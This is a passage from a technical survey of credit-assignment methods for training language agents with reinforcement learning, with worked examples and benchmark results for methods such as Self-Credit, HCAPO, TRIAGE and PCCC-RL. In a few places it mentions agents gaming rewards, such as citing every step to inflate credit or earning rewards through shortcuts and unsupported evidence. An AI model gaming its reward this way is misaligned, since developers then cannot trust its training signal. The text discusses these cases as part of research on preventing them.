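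A simple check is to score several plausible wrong answers alongside the correct one. If a step raises all their scores by a similar amount, it has probably revealed only what kind of answer to expect. A more direct test is to remove the step or its result and measure what changes.

Many tasks have no single answer to score. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit coding agents, whose output can be a patch across several files, or assistants with open-ended requests. A model could score one reference patch, but a very different patch might work equally well. Similar methods for reasoning have the same restriction. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026), for example, measures progress on maths problems and assumes structured answers.

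### Self-Credit: citations checked against other rollouts

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses citations in the agent's own summaries to decide which steps should get more credit. When a transcript grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary that cites the earlier steps containing important evidence.

An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so Self-Credit compares citations across the group. It matches similar steps, such as searches that return mostly the same documents, and multiplies the GRPO advantage of each cited step:

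| Rollouts that cite a matching step | Multiplier in a successful rollout | Multiplier in a failed rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more successes, no failures | Largest boost | – |
| One success, no failures | Standard boost | – |
| Both successes and failures | 1 | 1 |
| Two or more failures, no successes | – | Stronger penalty |
| One failure, no successes | – | 1 |

Uncited steps keep their original advantage, and the stronger penalty fades during training. Unlike return decomposition, this method changes the total credit in an attempt. It also can't turn a negative advantage into a positive one or provide a signal in dead groups.

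A single unlucky rollout can cancel the boost. If A, B and D all cite the right search, the search has mixed results, so its multiplier is 1 and each rollout keeps its GRPO credit. If five rollouts make the right search and submit the request, there is a 41% chance that at least one times out. The rule doesn't account for how often a step led to success, which a simple average would capture.

Yin and colleagues trained the method on 747 BrowseComp-Plus questions and tested it on the other 83. SUPO uses summaries and doesn't assign credit to individual steps, while ECHO carries selected steps forward and gives them credit in successful attempts. Figures are accuracy in percent, and those for the full methods are averages over three seeds.

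| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3 | 27.7 |
| GiGPO | 38.2 | 26.1 |
| SUPO | 36.9 | 32.1 |
| ECHO | 41.4 | 32.1 |
| Self-Credit | 47.0 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit without group comparison | 41.0 | 28.9 |
| Self-Credit without the stronger penalty | 34.9 | 26.5 |
| Self-Credit applied to all steps | 42.2 | 27.7 |
| Self-Credit with random citations | 38.6 | 32.5 |

Self-Credit leads ECHO by 5.6 points with the larger model, or about five questions. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove the uncertainty from such a small test set. On two other research benchmarks, Self-Credit beats the best alternative by 4.9 and 4.7 points with a small Gemma model.

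The ablations suggest that rewarding the steps an agent cites can be harmful without a check. When cited steps were rewarded without the group comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.2 points lower than with SUPO, which gives no step-level credit. Without the stronger penalty, the same model learned to search too much and failed to settle on an answer.

### AgentOPSD: updating a belief about success

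AgentOPSD doesn't need a known answer or citations, but it does need written advice about how to do the task. Li (2026), in *AgentOPSD*, takes each action from a finished attempt and computes its probability twice with the same model, once with the advice in the prompt and once without. The log of the ratio is the evidence from step k:

eₖ = log [π(aₖ | sₖ, advice) / π(aₖ | sₖ)]

Positive evidence means that the advice makes the action more likely. AgentOPSD uses this evidence to update a belief B about the chance of success, starting from the group's success rate B₀:

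cₖ = γ cₖ₋₁ + eₖ

log [Bₖ / (1 − Bₖ)] = log [B₀ / (1 − B₀)] + cₖ

The decay γ, set to 0.95 in the main experiments, gives older evidence less weight. A step's importance is the change in belief, Bₖ − Bₖ₋₁, so the same evidence counts for less when success or failure already looks likely.

In the order exchange, perfect advice would make the agent choose as it does in its successful attempts, raising the probability of the right search from 1/3 to 0.6. The belief would then rise from 0.5 to 0.64 after the right search and fall to about 0.38 after a wrong one, whereas the true chances of success are 0.9 and 0.3. The belief moves in the right direction but by too little, because an exact update would compare the agent's choices in successes with its choices in failures. AgentOPSD replaces the choices in failures with the agent's ordinary choices, which are a good substitute only when success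 is rare. Li therefore treats the belief as a relative measure of support and does not claim that it is calibrated.

AgentOPSD then compares each change in belief with the final result. Steps that raised the belief most get more of the positive advantage in a successful attempt and less of the penalty in a failed one. The multiplier stays between 0.5 and 1.5 at the settings used, so D's correct search would still get a negative advantage, though a smaller one. As with Self-Credit, dead groups provide no signal. The method requires one extra pass through the model for each attempt.

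On ALFWorld, AgentOPSD raised the success rate from GRPO's 75.0% to 84.4% with a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 81.2% to 89.1% with a 7-billion-parameter model. StepOPSD, which uses the evidence from each step without a running belief, reached 73.4% and 88.4%. Tracking a belief therefore gave an advantage of 11.0 percentage points with the smaller model but only 0.7 with the larger one.

Li's ablations with the larger model show a bigger effect. Replacing the belief changes with the raw evidence lowered success to 82.8%, and removing the starting success rate lowered it to 78.9%. However, changing γ from its usual 0.95 also affected success, which was 87.5% at 1.0, 82.0% at 0.9 and 85.2% at 0.8, with no clear pattern. The small change from 0.95 to 0.9 therefore lowered success by about 7 points, roughly as much as replacing the belief changes did.

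## Judging and relabeling actions in hindsight

AgentOPSD compares an action's probability with and without written advice. Hindsight credit assignment makes a similar comparison, with and without knowledge of the attempt's result. An action that is more common among successes than among all attempts probably helped. Hindsight relabeling identifies another task that a finished attempt would have solved, which can turn a failure into a correct demonstration of that task.

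### The hindsight formula

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare the agent's ordinary probability of an action, π(a | s), with h(a | s, z), the probability that the agent chose a, given that the return turned out to be z. When the reward is 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives:

h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

With the order open, the agent makes the right search in 1/3 of cases and then succeeds 90% of the time, so 30% of all cases have both the right search and a success. Half of all cases succeed, so the right search appears in 60% of successes. Its ratio is 0.6 / 0.333 = 1.8, the same as 0.9 / 0.5. The wrong search appears in the other 40% of successes, so its ratio is 0.4 / 0.667 = 0.6.

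Harutyunyan and colleagues turn this comparison into an advantage by averaging over the attempts in which the agent takes the action:

A(s, a) = E[ (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, Z)) × Z ]

Suppose an agent chooses the right search with probability 0.333, and 60% of its successful attempts used that search. The credit for an action is the attempt's return Z, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, multiplied by 1 minus the ratio of the action's original probability to its probability given the outcome. A success after the right search therefore gives that search a credit of 1 − 0.333 / 0.6 = +0.44. The right search succeeds 90% of the time, so its average credit is +0.4, which is its true advantage. A success after the wrong search gives that search a credit of −0.67. This search succeeds 30% of the time, so its average credit is −0.2.

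| Rollout | Steps from the open order | Hindsight credit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Right search; request succeeds | +0.44, 0 |
| B | Wrong search; back; right search; request succeeds | −0.67, +0.40, +0.44, 0 |
| C | Wrong search; wrong exchange submitted | 0, 0 |
| D | Right search; request times out | 0, 0 |

B's wrong search now gets negative credit even though the attempt succeeded, and the timeout no longer lowers the credit for D's right search. But failures have a return of zero, so they contribute nothing. The formula also assumes that every action could lead to every return. Submitting the wrong exchange never leads to success, so it always gets 0, although its true advantage is −0.3. Going back averages +0.2, so the gap between the two actions is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the agent would still learn to go back, but more slowly.

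In practice, h is unknown, so Harutyunyan and colleagues train a separate model to predict, from the state and the outcome, which action the agent took. This is manageable with a few possible actions, but harder for a language agent, which can phrase the same search in thousands of ways.

### HCAPO: the agent as its own judge

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, replace the separate model with the agent itself. Their method, HCAPO, works in five stages:

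1. It adds the successful end state to the prompt and computes the probability the agent would now give to each action it took. For an action of several tokens, it uses the average log-probability per token.
2. It divides this by the average for all the actions in the same rollout and clips extreme values. The result is the ratio ρ.
3. It multiplies ρ by the discounted final reward to get a step's estimated action value.
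4. It normalizes this estimate within the group, as GRPO does with final rewards.
5. It adds the weighted result to the GRPO advantage. In successful rollouts, it first replaces any negative step score with zero.

The second stage departs from the original formula. Tan and colleagues correctly argue that an action's ordinary probability is its hindsight probability averaged over all possible outcomes, but HCAPO averages over different actions with one outcome, which gives another quantity. The table shows the effect on rollout B, assuming the agent's hindsight probabilities are exact and ignoring the clipping.

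| Step in B | Probability beforehand | Probability given success | True ratio | HCAPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer lookup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Open the order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Wrong search | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Back to the order | 0.6 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.20 |
| Right search | 0.33 | 0.6 | 1.80 | 0.72 |
| Submit the request | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |

HCAPO ranks the right search above the wrong one but below the customer lookup, which the agent would have done anyway. If the end state includes the correct product's name, the agent would probably give the right search a probability near 1 and the wrong one near 0, so the right search would tie with the lookup. HCAPO is therefore better at identifying unnecessary steps than decisive ones.

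The other stages limit what it can correct. HCAPO never makes a step's score negative in a successful rollout, so B's wrong search keeps its full GRPO advantage of +1. In a failed rollout, multiplying by a reward of zero removes all differences between the steps, so D's right search gets the same penalty as C's wrong one.

Tan and colleagues used the same benchmarks and settings as the GiGPO experiments and copied the baseline results from earlier papers. HCAPO's results are percentages averaged over three seeds.

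| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, dividing by standard deviation | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |

HCAPO clearly beats GRPO, but its lead over GiGPO is mostly smaller than the variation between seeds. On WebShop with the larger model, GiGPO with F = 1 reached 75.2%, higher than HCAPO's result. An optional step that spreads credit over neighbouring actions raised HCAPO's ALFWorld result with the larger model to 96.9%.

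On seven question-answering datasets, the paper reports that HCAPO averages 44.3% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 48.3% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 42.1% and 47.2% for GiGPO. However, HCAPO's individual scores in the same table average only 43.5% and 47.3%, so the two methods are practically tied with the larger model.

Agents trained with HCAPO took about 5.8 steps per WebShop task, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to lower credit for redundant actions. The discount on the final reward may also contribute, as it does in GiGPO. The extra scoring takes only 8.3% of training time because the model processes existing text without generating any.

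*GraphHCA* (2026) removes the extra pass by estimating the other side of the Bayes formula. It divides the chance of success from the next state by the chance from the current one, which for the right search is again 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. In this form, hindsight credit divides the same two state values that a TD error subtracts, so it also needs them to be accurate.

### A judge that sees the reference answer

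An ordinary language model can also judge actions in hindsight, with the advantage that it can explain its reasons. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, give a frozen model the question, the whole attempt and the correct answer. Like the critic in SWEET-RL, the judge therefore has information that the agent lacks. It marks each search Good or Bad, depending on whether the search led toward useful information. A Good search gets a reward of 1 and a Bad one gets 0, and CriticSearch converts these into shares:

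share of search t = reward of search t / total reward of all searches in the attempt

advantage = α × share + (1 − α) × GRPO advantage

Suppose an attempt contains four searches, of which two are Good, and α is 0.5. If the attempt succeeds with a GRPO advantage of +1, the Good searches get +0.75 each and the Bad ones +0.5. If it fails with an advantage of −1, the Good searches get −0.25 each and the Bad ones −0.5. The final result still determines the sign, but Good searches get more credit than Bad ones either way. In a dead group, the GRPO part is zero, but Good searches still get positive credit.

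Because credit is divided among the Good searches in an attempt, a search can lose credit when other searches were also useful. A single Good search gets a share of 1, while each of four Good searches gets only 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using a judge of the same size as the agent and allowing up to four searches. Across four datasets of questions that require several facts, the smaller agent gave exactly the right answer 34.3% of the time and the larger one 38.4%, compared with 29.6% and 36.2% for StepSearch, the best earlier method with step rewards. StepSearch used a different training recipe, so the comparison within Zhang and colleagues' own setup is more informative. There, training on the final reward alone collapsed after about 400 steps, while training with the judge's marks continued to improve.

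Knowing the answer makes the judge's task easier, but it can also cause hindsight bias. A sensible query may find nothing useful because the search engine ranks the right document fourth and the agent sees only the top three. The judge may then mark the query Bad because its results were unhelpful.

### TRIAGE: credit by role

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, avoid part of this problem by hiding the final result from the judge. It sees an action together with up to five actions before it and five after it, including the environment's responses, and assigns one of four roles. Each role has a fixed credit c:

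| Role | Meaning | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | Completes part of the task | +1 |
| Useful exploration | Finds new information | +0.5 |
| No progress | Changes nothing, does no harm | −0.1 |
| Regression | Causes damage or repeats a step without learning anything | −0.5 |

TRIAGE multiplies the credit by λ, adds it to the GRPO advantage and normalizes the results across the batch. λ is 0.4 for question answering with search and 0.2 for ALFWorld and WebShop.

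At λ = 0.2, before the normalization, the advantage of D's right search would rise from −1 to −0.8 because it counts as decisive progress. B's wrong search is harder to classify. If the judge treats it as a first look at a product, it counts as exploration and its advantage rises from +1 to +1.1. If the judge treats it as a mistake, it counts as regression and its advantage falls to +0.9. The result therefore depends on how the roles are worded as well as on the judge's ability.

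Xu and colleagues work out when the roles help. Let δ be an action's true advantage minus its GRPO advantage, which is the error that TRIAGE tries to correct. The average squared error changes by:

λ² E[c²] − 2λ E[c δ]

The first term is always positive, so the correction helps only if the credits agree with the errors strongly enough to outweigh that term. Even a reasonably good judge can make the estimates worse if λ is too large.

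TRIAGE achieved higher success rates than GRPO with two models on all three tasks. It also beat a version in which the same judge, with the same context, gave only a numerical score. This suggests that sorting actions by role adds to the benefit of using a judge. In the ablations, most of the gain came from finding regressions inside successful attempts, such as B's wrong search. Completed attempts also took 10.4% fewer steps than with GRPO on ALFWorld and 14.8% fewer on WebShop.

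### Imagined and re-executed alternatives

HCAPO, CriticSearch and TRIAGE all rely on a model's judgment of what an action contributed. Counterfactual credit instead depends on what would have happened if the agent had skipped the action or done something else. A model can predict that outcome, or the developer can restore the earlier state, make the change and let the agent finish.

Imagining the outcome of an alternative action is faster than re-executing it, but the model may not know how the environment behaves. A model that has never seen the shop's requests time out would probably put the chance of success after the right search at 100%, when it is actually 90%. For this reason, Zhang classes simulated futures as proxies. Re-executing the alternative shows what happens in the real environment, provided that both versions start from the same restored state and continue under the same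 rules.

The credit estimated by deleting a step depends on what happens after the deletion. If someone removes the customer lookup from rollout A and replays the remaining steps unchanged, the exchange fails, and the lookup appears to deserve all the credit. If the agent can choose its next action, it does the lookup again and the result doesn't change. The second estimate is closer to the lookup's advantage, which is zero.

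CCPO uses deletion to assign credit between two models that solve maths problems together, where one works through the problem and the other writes the solution. It compares the team's result with an estimate of the result without one model's contribution. This worked better than a shared reward on the main test, but results were mixed on some harder or smaller tests.

*The Trace Is the State* (2026) presents C3, which assigns credit to messages in teams of language models by replacing them. At a recorded decision point, C3 samples at least two alternative messages from the same agent. For each one, it resets the system to that point, inserts the message and lets the rest of the team finish. The credit for a message is its average result minus the average result of the other messages.

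Suppose the agent tries three searches from the open order, and the two right ones succeed while the wrong one fails. Subtracting the average result of the other two from each search's result gives each right search 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and the wrong one 0 − 1 = −1. Over many samples, the average approaches +0.4 for right searches and −0.2 for wrong ones. The agent itself generates the alternatives, so their average result is the value of the state.

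*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents PROVER, a method that combines a judge with re-execution. The judge selects which part of an attempt to examine, and new continuations in the environment determine that part's credit. A poor judge can waste continuations on an unimportant step, but it can't give that step false credit by itself.

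### Replaying only some of the decisions

*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Meng, 2026) proposed CVT-RL to stop agents from earning rewards with unsupported evidence or shortcuts. CVT-RL combined counterfactual credit with other checkable rewards and a test of whether each intervention was valid. A rewritten version of the paper, *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), replaces CVT-RL with PCCC-RL. The new version's main text doesn't repeat CVT-RL's success or reward-hacking rates, so the usable evidence comes from PCCC-RL.

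PCCC-RL restores the state before a decision, runs the chosen action and one alternative, and has the same agent finish both branches. To save computation, it trains a predictor to estimate each action's credit, replays a random selection of decisions and corrects the predictions:

credit = d + (S / q) × (D − d)

Here d is the predicted credit, D is the difference between the two results, q is the chance of a replay, and S is 1 if the replay happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose the predicted credit is +0.2, the true credit is +0.4 and q is 0.25. Three times in four, there is no replay and the action keeps its credit of +0.2. When there is a replay, the credit averages 0.2 + 4 × (0.4 − 0.2) = +1.0, so the overall average is +0.4, which matches the true credit. The credit from a single replay can be far from this average. If the chosen action succeeds and the alternative fails, D is 1 and the credit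 is 0.2 + 4 × (1 − 0.2) = +3.4.

PCCC-RL must choose the alternative action for its replay based only on what happened before the decision, not on the action the agent took. Suppose a developer compares the right search with another right search, but the wrong search with a malformed tool call that always fails. The right search gets 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the wrong search gets 0.3 − 0 = +0.3. Both comparisons are accurate, but training on them would favour the wrong search.

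Meng and colleagues tested PCCC-RL with a 7-billion-parameter model on three question-answering datasets. An answer counted only if it was correct and came with all the supporting evidence. Each method could generate up to 100 million tokens in training, including replays. The results are percentages averaged over eight seeds.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3 | 29.5 | 48.1 |
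| Constrained baseline without replays | 51.8 | 31.0 | 50.4 |
| Same access to replays, without the correction | 52.5 | 33.0 | 50.4 |
| C3, adapted to this task | 55.8 | 35.9 | 52.4 |
| PCCC-RL | 56.7 | 36.8 | 52.2 |

C3 and PCCC-RL both improved on the baseline without replays, but differed little from each other. At the largest computing budget that Meng and colleagues compared on MuSiQue, C3 and a version that chose replays uniformly both beat PCCC-RL. PCCC-RL's selective replays are therefore most useful when computation is limited.

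The correction also had little effect in any one update. When updates started from the same checkpoint and used the same replays, it added 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, and neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Errors in the final score had a larger effect. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of these scores, the MuSiQue result fell from 36.8% to 30.2%, below the baseline without replays.

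### Turning failures into demonstrations

None of these comparisons gives an agent a success to learn from if every attempt fails. Hindsight relabeling provides one by changing the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 as Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), mainly for robot arms that had to move objects to a target. The procedure is:

1. Give the agent a goal as part of its input, and record its attempt.
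2. Choose a state that the attempt actually reached, either at the end or along the way, and treat it as a new goal.
3. Recalculate the rewards as if the agent had been pursuing the new goal all along.
4. Train on both the original and the relabeled versions.

A robot that misses its target still pushes the object somewhere, so even when every attempt fails, the attempts include successes at other goals. By learning to reach many places, the robot gradually learns to reach the ones it was assigned.

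In rollout C, the customer wants one product, but the agent finds another and submits an exchange for it. Every step would have been correct if the instruction had asked for the second product. A developer can therefore change the instruction to ask for that product, check that the shop recorded the exchange, and use C as a demonstration. GRPO still discourages those actions under the original instruction, which is consistent with the demonstration because the agent sees a different request in each case.

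In the order exchange, 8 out of 9 failures are wrong exchanges, so most failures can become demonstrations of this kind. The rest are timeouts like D, where no exchange took place, so the developer could relabel D only with a smaller goal, such as finding the right product.

HER relies on off-policy training because the agent chose its actions while pursuing a goal other than the relabeled one. GRPO is designed for actions that the current agent produced under the same instruction, so for a language agent it is simpler to use relabeled attempts for ordinary fine-tuning or as examples in the prompt.

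Language agents also need a new written instruction, which a language model can write from the record of the attempt. *Learn-by-Interact* (Su et al., 2025) creates training data this way, by summarizing what an agent did and turning the summary into a task. Hu et al. (2025) had a model identify other goals that a failed attempt could have achieved and write an efficient route to each one. Their agent keeps these routes in memory instead of updating its weights.

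Writing a new route also addresses a weakness of plain relabeling, which treats the whole attempt as correct instead of dividing the credit among its steps. If C had included three useless searches before the wrong exchange, fine-tuning on the relabeled attempt would teach the agent to repeat them.

### When relabeling teaches the wrong lesson

Some relabeled goals are trivial. Every attempt at the order exchange opens the order, so every failure could become a demonstration of "open this customer's order". The agent already does this perfectly, so thousands of such examples would only crowd out useful ones. Developers can discard goals that were already met at the start or that the current agent nearly always achieves.

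Other goals are ones nobody would request. A model summarizing a confused attempt might write "look at two unrelated products, return to the order and exchange the item for the second one". The attempt follows this instruction exactly, but real customers don't describe an agent's detours. An agent trained on many such instructions learns to handle requests that spell out every step. Comparing the new instructions with real ones and removing details that could only come from the transcript reduces this mismatch.

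An attempt can also reach a goal by chance. Suppose the agent searches for a blue kettle, and in 5% of cases the shop shows a red one because the blue one is out of stock. Relabeling those attempts as requests for a red kettle produces demonstrations in which searching for "blue kettle" always leads to a red one, though it does so only 5% of the time. More data doesn't help, because relabeling selects only the attempts in which the shop showed a red kettle. The developer can restore the starting state, repeat the recorded actions several times and keep the demonstration only if they usually reach the new goal.

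## Separating good decisions from good luck

Rollout D fails even though the agent found the right product, and rollout B succeeds even though the agent first found the wrong one. Any method can assign credit wrongly when it relies on a single attempt, because the result depends on chance as well as on the agent's decisions.

### Where chance enters

Tools time out, and prices, stock and search rankings on web pages change between visits. In customer-service tasks, a language model often plays the user, and its replies vary from run to run. In software tasks, a flaky test can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code.

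The agent's own sampling is another source of chance. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses data from 22 models that each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. The same model can succeed on one run of a task and fail on another, and the paper proposes that many failures come from unlucky sampling rather than a lack of ability. Whether a sampled choice counts as luck depends on which step is getting the credit. B's wrong search is a poor decision when judging the search step, but bad luck when judging the earlier customer lookup.

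How an agent responds to a fault is also a decision. *ComplexMCP* (2026), which tests agents on a large collection of simulated tools, reports that models tend to abandon tasks after temporary tool errors. If the agent in D could resend its request, giving up would be a mistake even though the timeout was bad luck.

### Splitting the TD error

Without a discount, the TD error has two parts:

δ = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + [r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

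The first bracket is the action part, which is the advantage. The second is the chance part, which measures how much better or worse the environment's response was than the average response to that action.

For the exchange request, the action part is 0 because the agent has no other option, so the TD errors of +0.1 in A and −0.9 in D are entirely due to chance. Over many requests, these errors average zero. The chance part averages zero for every action because Q(s, a) is defined as the average of r + V(s′).

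Adding up both parts along each rollout separates the agent's decisions from its luck:

| Rollout | Starting value | Action parts | Chance parts | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = +0.4 | +0.1 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | +0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |

The decisions in A, B and D have the same total, and only the timeout separates D from the two successes.

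Leaving the chance part in the credit adds noise but no bias. Removing it requires an estimate of Q as well as V, so an ordinary critic, which estimates only V, isn't enough. Even with the chance part removed, the agent's choice of tool still affects its credit, because Q includes each tool's average reliability. If a second way of submitting the request worked 99% of the time, choosing it would have a positive action part.

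### Learning the split from complete attempts

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, estimate both parts from recorded attempts. They treat the environment as a second player, "nature", whose moves are its responses to the agent. Without a discount, their equation is the sum in the table:

final reward = V(start) + sum of action parts + sum of chance parts

The method trains networks to predict the three terms and minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. Many wrong answers would also add up correctly, such as one that attributes every success to luck. Two constraints rule these out: the action parts must average to zero over the agent's choices in each state, and the chance parts must average to zero over the environment's possible responses to each action.

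In the exchange request, a success and a timeout differ by 1 in the final reward, so their chance parts must also differ by 1. The second constraint requires that 0.9 times the success's chance part plus 0.1 times the timeout's equal zero. The chance parts must therefore be +0.1 for the success and −0.9 for the timeout.

Pan and Schölkopf prove that the true values solve this problem, and that they are the only solution if the data cover every possible transition. The attempts can come from earlier versions of the agent. However, the second constraint requires the probability of each response, which is usually unknown, so they train another model to sort responses into a limited set of codes and estimate how likely each code is.

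The experiments used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. Including the chance term clearly improved scores in games with random events and made no difference in games without them. According to the paper, the extra model adds computation and settings to tune. It would probably be harder to train for a language agent, because the environment's response to a single action can be a whole web page.

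### Using hindsight without biasing the gradient

Information that arrives after an action can also help remove luck from the credit the action receives. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, a beginner who plays football badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. An ordinary baseline puts the chance of winning at 50%, so the win reinforces Alice's mistakes. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill would have predicted the win and given Alice almost no credit for it.

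Their method subtracts a baseline that depends on the state and on some later information Φ:

credit = G − V(s, Φ)

The average gradient provably stays correct if Φ is independent of the action given the state. The variance of the credit is then no higher than with an ordinary baseline.

Suppose the timeouts in the order exchange come from outages, and the shop's request service is down for all of one attempt in ten. The agent's chances stay the same. The developer learns about the outage afterwards from the service's records, so Φ is whether the service was down. During an outage, success is impossible and the baseline is 0. Otherwise, the chance of success with the order open is 0.556.

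D's right search now gets 0 − 0 = 0 instead of −0.5, so the outage no longer counts against the agent. A's right search gets 1 − 0.556 = +0.44. Right searches still average 0.9 × 0.44 = +0.4, and wrong ones still average −0.2.

The timeout message in the agent's transcript would be a worse choice for Φ. An agent can receive one only if it has found the right product, so the message contains information about the search. With that baseline, the two searches would average +0.42 and −0.21, which is slightly wrong. A baseline that used the final result would predict every reward perfectly and give every action zero credit.

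A developer can choose Φ by hand or train a network to extract it from the whole attempt. Mesnard and colleagues train theirs to predict the return, while a second network predicts the agent's action from Φ. They penalize the first network for including any information that helps the second predict the action.

In one test, an agent had to pick up a key, collect apples of random value and then open a door for a small reward. The randomness of the apple rewards made the benefit of picking up the key hard to detect. The method quickly learned to open the door, while an ordinary actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps to learn to open it 80% of the time. In a simpler task with very little noise, the method lost performance because Φ still contained some information about the action.

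Neither paper tests its method on language agents. SWEET-RL applies a related idea to such agents by giving its critic information hidden from the agent, but that information doesn't have to describe luck.

### AdaStep: trusting step credit less when luck dominates

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, don't try to remove luck from each step. They start from GiGPO, which compares the returns of actions taken from the same state, and reduce the weight of this comparison where luck explains most of the differences. Their weight for a state is:

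w(s) = variance of Q(s, a) across actions / total variance of the returns

The total variance is the variance between actions plus the average variance among repeats of the same action. The weight therefore also equals:

w(s) = 1 − average variance within actions / total variance

AdaStep can calculate this second form from returns GiGPO has already collected. The final advantage is A = Aᴱ + w(s) Aˢ, where Aᴱ is the trajectory advantage and Aˢ the step advantage. Wang and colleagues prove that w(s) minimizes the average squared error of the step advantage if the returns in a group are independent.

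With the order open and no discount, the variance between actions is 1/3 × 0.4² + 2/3 × 0.2² = 0.08, and the total variance is 0.25. The weight is therefore 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32. The other 68% of the variance comes from what happens after the search.

Small groups make the weight unreliable. With GiGPO's discount of 0.95, the true weight is 0.41, but the five searches in rollouts A to D give an estimate of 0.05. D's correct search would get an advantage of −0.53, compared with −1.05 under GiGPO. The penalty is smaller, but a positive weight can't change the sign of the step advantage.

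The estimate can also be too high. If N visits are divided among k equally good actions, the correct weight is zero, but chance differences give an average weight of (k − 1) / (N − 1). With eight visits and four actions, that average is 43%.

AdaStep estimates the weight only if the group contains at least two different actions and each occurs at least twice. Otherwise it uses a weight of 1. That default is wrong for the exchange request, where the agent has only one option and all the variation comes from luck.

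Wang and colleagues describe two successful WebShop attempts that both selected the correct flavor of a snack. One finished in 8 steps and the other took 23 because the agent later kept browsing. GiGPO gave the correct choice a credit of +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one, while AdaStep gave it +1.07 and +0.35.

The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. The ALFWorld figures are for familiar types of task.

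| Method | ALFWorld, 1.7B | ALFWorld, 4B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.7B | WebShop, 4B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.1 | 77.6 | 80.5 | 38.8 | 70.4 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 71.1 | 88.0 | 92.7 | 64.6 | 78.3 | 77.6 |
| AdaStep | 73.7 | 93.0 | 97.7 | 65.2 | 80.3 | 82.4 |

AdaStep's lead over GiGPO ranges from less than 1 to 5 points. On eight simple ScienceWorld tasks, the lead is 9.4 points with the smallest model but only 0.5 with the largest. AdaStep's calculation adds about 1% to the time GiGPO takes to compute credit.

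AdaStep's improvement over GiGPO depends on its default weight as well as its formula. The default of 1 keeps full step credit in groups where AdaStep can't measure luck. When Wang and colleagues changed it to 0, the larger model's success rate on ALFWorld fell to 92.2%, slightly below GiGPO's. When they instead used the average weight of the other groups, the same model's success rate on WebShop fell to 77.0%, also slightly below GiGPO's.

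A separate check gives more direct evidence that the weights improve the credit. Wang and colleagues took 3,666 groups of recorded WebShop steps and compared each method's credit with action averages from data they had set aside. AdaStep's average squared error was 34% lower than GiGPO's. Those averages are also noisy, so the check doesn't measure error against the true advantages.

### What a replay can prove

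Zhang gives two results about when an action's effect can be estimated from data. The first covers replays, in which a developer restores the same state twice, including its hidden conditions, takes the original action in one copy and an alternative in the other, and lets both continue under the same rules. These rules include which agent continues, how many steps it has and how the attempt is scored. The average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the difference in expected reward between the two actions under those rules.

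An action's credit depends on these conditions. In the order exchange, the right search is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 compared with the wrong search, but 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 compared with the agent's usual mix of searches. For the earlier agent that goes back after 90% of wrong searches, the right search is worth only +0.225 compared with the wrong one. All three figures are correct, so a credit estimate should specify the alternative action and the agent that continues.

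Zhang's other result is that text logs alone may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Imagine two tools, X and Y, and a hidden coin that decides which one the agent uses. The log contains the tool and the result but not the coin, and every attempt succeeds. Two different worlds could produce this log:

| Hidden coin | Tool used | Logged result | World 1: X / Y | World 2: X / Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
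| Heads | X | Success | Works / would fail | Works / would work |
| Tails | Y | Success | Would work / works | Would fail / works |

In world 1, X works for both coin results and Y works for only one, so X raises the success rate by 0.5. In world 2, X lowers it by 0.5. We can't tell the two worlds apart from this log, however much data it contains, because it never records what the unused tool would have done.

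The example depends on something hidden affecting both the agent's choice and the result. In ordinary training, the developer can record the agent's entire input and sample its action at random from known probabilities. Hidden conditions can then influence the choice only through that input, so comparing actions after identical inputs is fair. The problem arises when the log omits something the agent saw, such as a screenshot or an earlier message, or when the actions came from people whose reasons nobody recorded.

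### Noise in identical replays

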